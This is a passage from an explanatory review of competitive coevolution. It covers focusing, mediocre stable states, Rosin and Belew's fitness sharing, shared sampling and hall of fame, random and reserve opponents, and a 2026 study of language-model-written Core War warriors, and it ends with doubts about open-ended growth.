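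On a grid, reduced virulence helped at every population size. Cartlidge attributes this to the same families of hosts and parasites meeting repeatedly, which lets the parasites specialise in their neighbours' weaknesses. If that is right, a grid can make parasites too strong, even though keeping individuals in place on a grid helped in Pagie and Hogeweg's experiments. Pagie and Mitchell's weighting of rewards towards easier cases is much like reducing virulence, but tailored to one task.

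### Focusing

Two populations can also lose contact on some skills while still competing over others. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who face opponents with slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder wins points, so power keeps increasing. Mutations that damage accuracy or stamina accumulate because no opponent tests those abilities. The population ends up full of hard hitters who might lose to any competent all-round player.

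Watson and Pollack's largest-difference game shows how a contest can encourage players to neglect a skill. The winner is the player who scores higher on the skill where the two differ most. With two skills, (9,0) beats (4,4), because the players differ by 5 on the first skill and by 4 on the second. A player can keep winning by raising its best number and neglecting the other. The two-skill game has no intransitivity, because the player with the higher total always wins.

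Researchers had tended to blame intransitivity for the failures of coevolution. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity* (2003), Anthony Bucci and Pollack compared intransitivity with focusing in numbers games and found, contrary to expectations, that focusing in a transitive game could do more harm. Coevolution can therefore fail even in a game with no rock–paper–scissors relations.

How much harm focusing does depends on the algorithm. In the version of Bucci's game that Funes and Pujals analyse, a newcomer wins if it is higher on either number, so (4,2) can replace (3,9), gaining 1 and losing 7. But newcomers that are no better on either number lose, and the average winning step still raises each number by about 0.14. A single lineage whose members compete only with their own mutants therefore improves at both skills. Focusing is more dangerous with two populations, because all the opponents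 may come to concentrate on the same skill, and then nothing stops the other from declining.

### Mediocre stable states

Besides losing skills or going round in circles, populations can stop improving at a level far below what the game allows, which is called a "mediocre stable state". Sevan Ficici and Pollack studied this in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998). They linked the term, which they didn't coin there, to work that Peter Angeline and Pollack had published in 1994, and observed that programs that learn by playing themselves often end up in such a state.

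Ficici and Pollack's explanation is that coevolution fails when opponents can't learn from each other. They evolved programs that generate strings of bits against programs that try to predict the next bit. Predictors can't learn from a generator that none of them can predict. So Ficici and Pollack used two populations of predictors, one "friendly" and one "hostile", and rewarded generators for being predictable to the first and unpredictable to the second. The generators then had to be challenging but still learnable. Subtle changes to the rules determined whether an arms race developed, so competition alone was evidently not enough to produce one.

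Another explanation is collusion, in which both sides score reasonably well without playing well. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who throw every game they play as Black, so each side wins half its games without learning much chess. This requires no conscious agreement, because selection keeps whatever scores well enough. The example is not entirely convincing, because a mutant that tried to win as Black would sometimes succeed and should then spread. A mediocre state can last only if every small step away from it lowers a player's score.

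In Cartlidge and Bullock's matching game, hosts and parasites are strings of 100 bits. To win, a host has to match the parasite at 30 or more of the positions where the parasite has a 1, or at 30 or more of those where it has a 0. Which of the two counts is chosen at random, but the more 1s a parasite has, the more likely it is that the 1s count. The probability is 50% for a parasite with 50 ones and 88% for one with 57. Parasites therefore do best to stay near 50 ones, where they are hardest to predict.

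A host made entirely of 1s beats such a parasite whenever the 1s count, which is half the time. A host with a random mixture matches only about 25 of the 50 relevant positions and nearly always loses. To do well in both halves of the game, a host needs a mixture fitted to the parasites, but intermediate hosts score worse than the specialists. The specialists are therefore stuck at a local optimum, as can happen in ordinary evolution, but here the other population helps to keep them there.

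In a typical run with resource sharing, which gives extra credit for rare wins, the hosts split into two stable groups, one nearly all 1s and the other nearly all 0s, that together won about half their contests. Without resource sharing, the whole host population swung between the two extremes. So a technique that keeps a population diverse can stop cycling but produce a mediocre stable state instead. Reducing virulence to λ = 0.5 ended the split. Parasites no longer gained by being as hard to match as possible, so intermediate hosts could compete, and the hosts became generalists.

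Something similar happened when Pablo Funes, Elizabeth Sklar, Hugues Juillé and Pollack evolved computer players for Tron, a video game in which two players leave walls behind them as they move around an arena, and the first to crash loses. Players that had evolved only against one another tended to "live and let live", keeping out of each other's way instead of trying to trap their opponent. That is safe as long as everyone does it, but it prepares players poorly for an opponent who attacks.

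In 1997 the researchers put the game on the internet and let visitors play against the programs. Results against people determined which programs survived, while new ones continued to evolve in the background. The visitors gained nothing by keeping the truce, so passive programs lost. Progress was hard to measure because the visitors kept changing and regular players improved with practice, but a later statistical analysis by Funes and Pollack allowed for differences between opponents and found that the programs had become better at beating people. Unlike Hillis's networks and Sims's creatures, however, these programs had help from opponents who had learned to play outside the system.

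## Can the failures be repaired, and does competition then lead to open-ended growth?

The Tron programs improved because people played against them, but most coevolving populations have no outside opponents. In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed three techniques that work without them: competitive fitness sharing, shared sampling and the hall of fame.

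### Rosin and Belew's three techniques

Competitive fitness sharing is the same idea as the resource sharing that Werfel and colleagues used with cellular automata. If N hosts beat a parasite, each gets 1/N of a point, and a host's fitness is the total of its shares.

Suppose five hosts each play the same four parasites. Four of the hosts beat the first three parasites and lose to the last one. The fifth host beats only the last one. It has the fewest wins, so selection would probably remove it, along with the only known way to beat that parasite. With sharing, the hosts that beat a parasite split one point equally, so the four similar hosts score 0.75 each and the fifth host scores 1. As its offspring spread, more hosts beat the last parasite and the reward for doing so shrinks.

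The technique works against focusing because it makes a skill valuable again when most of the population has lost it. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) adds that sharing makes unbeatable parasites less likely. But sharing can't help once every host loses every contest, because there are no points to share.

Shared sampling reduces the number of contests by having each host meet only a small sample of parasites, chosen for strength and variety. *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (Lubberts and Miikkulainen, 2001) describes the procedure. The program first chooses the parasite that beat the most hosts in the previous generation, then one that did well against the hosts the first could not beat, and so on. Suppose parasite P beat hosts 1 to 6, Q beat hosts 1 to 5, and R beat only hosts 7 and 8. The program takes P and then R. It skips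 Q, which has more wins than R, because P beat every host that Q beat.

The hall of fame counters forgetting, and therefore cycling, by storing the best individual of every generation. Current individuals play a sample of these old champions as well as opponents from the present generation. A population that drops an old skill then starts losing to the champions that made the skill necessary.

Rosin and Belew tested their methods on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Nim has a known perfect strategy. If whoever takes the last object wins, a player should leave piles whose sizes, written in binary one above the other, have an even number of 1s in every column. The strategy gives the experimenter an exact standard, as counting exchanges did for Hillis.

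The blog post *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005) quotes a result for Nim, apparently from an earlier paper by Rosin and Belew. With well-tuned settings, evolution found a perfect strategy after about 150 million games, which is a lot for a rule that can be stated in one sentence. One population spent much of the run on strategies that opened with a wrong move. Such a strategy can never be perfect, but it is hard to beat if most of its other moves are good. The population eventually moved on from these strategies.

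Lubberts and Miikkulainen used a different game, Go, to measure what each technique contributed. They evolved neural networks to play on a small board, removed one technique at a time, and counted the generations until a network beat gnugo, a freely available Go program.

| Techniques in use | Average generations needed to beat gnugo |
|---|---|
| All three | 7 |
| No hall of fame | 12 |
| No shared sampling | 20 |
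| No fitness sharing | 29 |

All three seem to help, but gnugo was a weak opponent on such small boards, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily. Lubberts and Miikkulainen also don't report how many runs the averages cover. The test is especially unsuited to judging the hall of fame, which holds only seven champions after seven generations, when the networks have little to forget.

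They also evolved networks directly against gnugo. These took 18 generations to beat it and then stopped improving, since there was nothing left to gain. In a typical run, the coevolved networks beat gnugo after 5 generations and went on to beat all the networks that had evolved against it.

### The cost of a long memory

As a hall of fame fills up, the current opponents matter less. If an individual meets ten opponents drawn at random from the hall, the newest champion has a 10% chance of being among them when the hall has 100 members and a 1% chance when it has 1,000.

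Nolfi and Floreano added a hall of fame to their predator and prey robots. According to Miconi and Channon's *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, the robots became better at beating their own ancestors, as intended. But in the more complex set-ups, robots evolved without the hall of fame beat robots evolved with it more often than the reverse. Miconi and Channon explain this as a kind of "ossification", in which selection becomes tailored to the opponents that happened to arise in one run. The hall of fame had produced more historical progress but less global progress. Because this happened only in some of the set-ups, it is a reason not to rely on a hall of fame alone, but it doesn't show that one usually does harm.

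Miconi and Channon tried to make the population serve as its own archive. In their algorithm, individuals meet at random, and the program replaces any individual that has lost N contests. Good individuals stay for a long time and keep testing newcomers until the others catch up.

When Miconi and Channon ran the first version on Sims's cube contest with two populations, the two soon lost contact. They solved this by matching two creatures from the same population against the same opponent and counting a defeat for whichever scored lower. A creature that ends up 2 units from the cube then does better than one that ends up 5 units away, even if the opponent beats them both. The solution requires graded scores, so it wouldn't work in a game that records only wins and losses. Sims's own method has the same protection, because he graded scores and matched every creature with the same champion.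 Loss of contact is therefore a less likely explanation for his one-sided runs than it first appears.

Sims's method had a different weakness. Some creatures moved well only when their opponent was in the expected position, so an opponent could beat them by staying still or falling over. This crude opponent then became champion, and the other population had to adapt to it. Miconi and Channon had earlier found the reverse problem. When one side produced an unbeatable champion, the other side promoted whichever creature lost to it least badly, even if that creature did poorly against almost every other opponent.

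Which algorithm did better depended on the details of the setup. In the first comparison, the new algorithm, with N set at 2, beat Sims's method by a wide margin. Miconi and Channon then rebuilt Sims's method to be closer to the original, with 20% of creatures surviving each generation instead of 50%, and simplified the creatures' sensors. Sims's method then won clearly. After they revised the new algorithm as well, it matched Sims's method, but only late in the runs.

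### Random opponents in Othello

The simplest way to avoid adapting to one set of opponents is to draw new ones at random. Siang Yew Chong and colleagues did this for the board game Othello and found that players trained this way generalised better than coevolved ones. If random opponents are enough, there is little reason to evolve any. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) investigated why random opponents had worked so well.

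Jaśkowski and colleagues used players that were lists of 64 weights, one for each square of the board. For each legal move, a player adds up the weights of the squares its pieces would hold and subtracts those of its opponent's squares, then picks the move with the highest total. A random player has random weights. They ran five methods 120 times each, with a million games per run, and tested the final players against random players and players from the other methods.

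| Opponents during evolution | Score against random players | Score against the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| A second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| The same population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| The same population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| A second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Chong's result held up, and a mixture of random opponents and a second population closed the gap. But scoring against random players favours the method that trained on them, and random players are weak. Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 of them, and none averaged 80% against other random players, while even the worst of the five methods scored about that. Against stronger opponents, the players that had trained only on random ones came fourth out of five. Whether coevolution works in Othello therefore depends on the opponents used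 to test it.

Adding random players improved both kinds of coevolution on both measures. The reason isn't obvious, since random players can hardly challenge a player that has evolved for many generations. Jaśkowski and colleagues suspect that the random players prevent forgetting. A player that has forgotten some basic skill will lose to a few of them, even if none of its current rivals would exploit the weakness.

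Members of the second population earned points for telling players apart, so an opponent that beat everyone earned nothing. Like reduced virulence, this discourages disengagement, but the experimenter doesn't have to choose how harsh the opponents should be. The two-population method without random players still came last on both measures, so opponents that distinguish between players are not enough on their own.

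### Keeping some opponents in reserve

Machine-learning researchers often set aside some examples to check whether a program has learned something general. Simione and Nolfi did the same with opponents in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019). They evolved 80 simulated predator robots and 80 prey in a square arena. In each phase, 10 robots from one side evolved for 100 generations against 10 opponents, chosen to be strong and to have different weaknesses. The program then tested the 10 new robots and the 80 old ones against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. A robot that improved against its 10 training opponents but got worse against the other 70 was likely to be eliminated.

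Simione and Nolfi ran this method five times for 150,000 generations, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had lasted only a few hundred. To estimate global progress, they tested robots from different stages against the opponents of the final generation. Predators improved significantly until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. With only five runs, small later gains would be hard to detect, so progress may have slowed rather than stopped.

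By contrast, Simione and Nolfi found no evidence of historical or global progress in ordinary coevolution over the same 150,000 generations. Each robot met all 80 opponents, so the failure was not due to too few tests. A simpler version of the full method kept the check against reserve opponents but no longer chose the training opponents for variety. It progressed for about as long as the full method, although its final robots did worse against those from the full method. The check therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement.

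The robots' behaviour also became more complex, measured by how much their speed and direction changed from moment to moment. Complexity rose until about generation 90,000 and correlated strongly with performance. The measure is crude, since a robot that twitches pointlessly also scores highly, and Simione and Nolfi accept that it wouldn't suit every kind of robot.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, by Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca, compared the method with reserve opponents, called "Generalist", with three others. "Archive" uses a hall of fame. "Maxsolve*" limits the hall to 25,000 members and discards those that do consistently worse than another member. "Archive*" has ten populations contribute to one hall, which makes the opponents more varied. Each method had ten runs and the same amount of simulated time. Nolfi and Pagliuca then took the best predator and the best prey from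 each run and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. A predator scores more the sooner it catches the prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist's lead was statistically significant for both predators and prey. Archive* clearly beat Archive, but its lead over Maxsolve* was not significant when the two methods' robots met directly. All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so without setbacks.

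These results are more favorable to the hall of fame than Nolfi and Floreano's were. It came last, but its robots improved. The hall may not be the only cause, because every method used a modern evolutionary algorithm that carries over some of the direction of earlier changes. Nolfi and Pagliuca say this can help robots remain effective against earlier opponents. They didn't include ordinary coevolution in the comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the hall contributed.

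Even the best robots had odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

### Language models that write their own opponents

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and a warrior wins by making all the others crash. It can, for example, overwrite its opponents' instructions or copy itself to several places to be harder to stop.

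A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round, Kumar and colleagues evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of previous rounds, which did not change. Within a round, they preserved variety by letting a warrior replace only others that behaved similarly.

They first evolved one warrior against each of 294 fixed, human-written warriors. Between them, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single warrior managed only 27.9% on average, because each had evolved to beat its own target and little else.

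Kumar and colleagues then made 96 runs with many rounds and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that they had not met during evolution. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of these warriors, so the gains generalized. One of the stronger evolved warriors beat or tied with 84.5% of them. The language model can't have got far by reproducing human designs, because the warriors it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human ones on average.

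Testing warriors against more past champions also reduced cycling. When each new warrior had to face up to ten previous champions instead of one, the number of rock–paper–scissors trios fell by 77%. But warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest champion. This fits Funes and Pujals's finding that a lineage can keep cycling and still improve on average.

The warriors' behaviour changed less and less over the rounds. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this because, as in a hall of fame, each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. They were more surprised that separate runs converged on similar behaviour, although the code remained different. The trend was weak, and at the rate they estimated, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Still, the warriors seem to be gradually approaching one good all-round strategy rather than endlessly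 finding new ones.

### Hopes and doubts about open-ended growth

Rosin and Belew hoped that new parasites would drive hosts to "ever-greater levels of complexity and performance". Sims suggested in 1994 that it might be easier to evolve virtual creatures with intelligent behaviour than to design them. His creatures support the modest version of this claim, since he did not design their bodies or movements. They don't show that the process would have continued, and few of them could even follow a moving cube.

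Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, argue that solutions need to be able to become more complex as they evolve. Their method starts with simple neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A growing network can build on the skills it has, whereas a network of fixed size may have to overwrite an old skill to learn a new one. That would remove one obstacle to open-ended growth, but it wouldn't by itself stop selection from favouring changes that work only against the current opponents. Simione and Nolfi list an earlier experiment by Stanley and Miikkulainen among those that showed no evidence of global progress.

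Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself or its earlier versions, gives stronger support to the hopeful view. Kumar and colleagues credit it with major advances in backgammon, Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II. Programs trained this way have beaten leading human players, which is a strong independent test of their ability. However, these systems also relied on other methods, such as searching ahead or storing past opponents, and the rules of each game limited what there was to learn, so a program could become superhuman at Go without getting better at anything else.

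Simione and Nolfi wrote in 2019 that no earlier competitive coevolution experiment had shown long-term global progress. They achieved it only by eliminating robots that had adapted too narrowly, and they accept that even this method doesn't guarantee progress against every possible opponent. Casas likewise concludes that coevolutionary algorithms still need careful design and tuning for each problem.

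Miconi and Channon question whether evolution has any built-in drive towards complexity, and cite Dawkins, John Maynard Smith and Stephen Jay Gould as having rejected the idea. The complexity of the most complex organisms can rise over time without such a drive, because if life starts out about as simple as it can be, random change can only spread towards greater complexity.

Nolfi and Pagliuca leave open whether the progress they measured could continue without limit. Their experiments may not be able to settle the question, because a two-wheeled robot can do only so much in an arena three metres across. If such robots stop improving, the algorithm may have failed, or they may already be close to the best possible play. In Nim the experimenter can tell which is true, because the perfect strategy is known.
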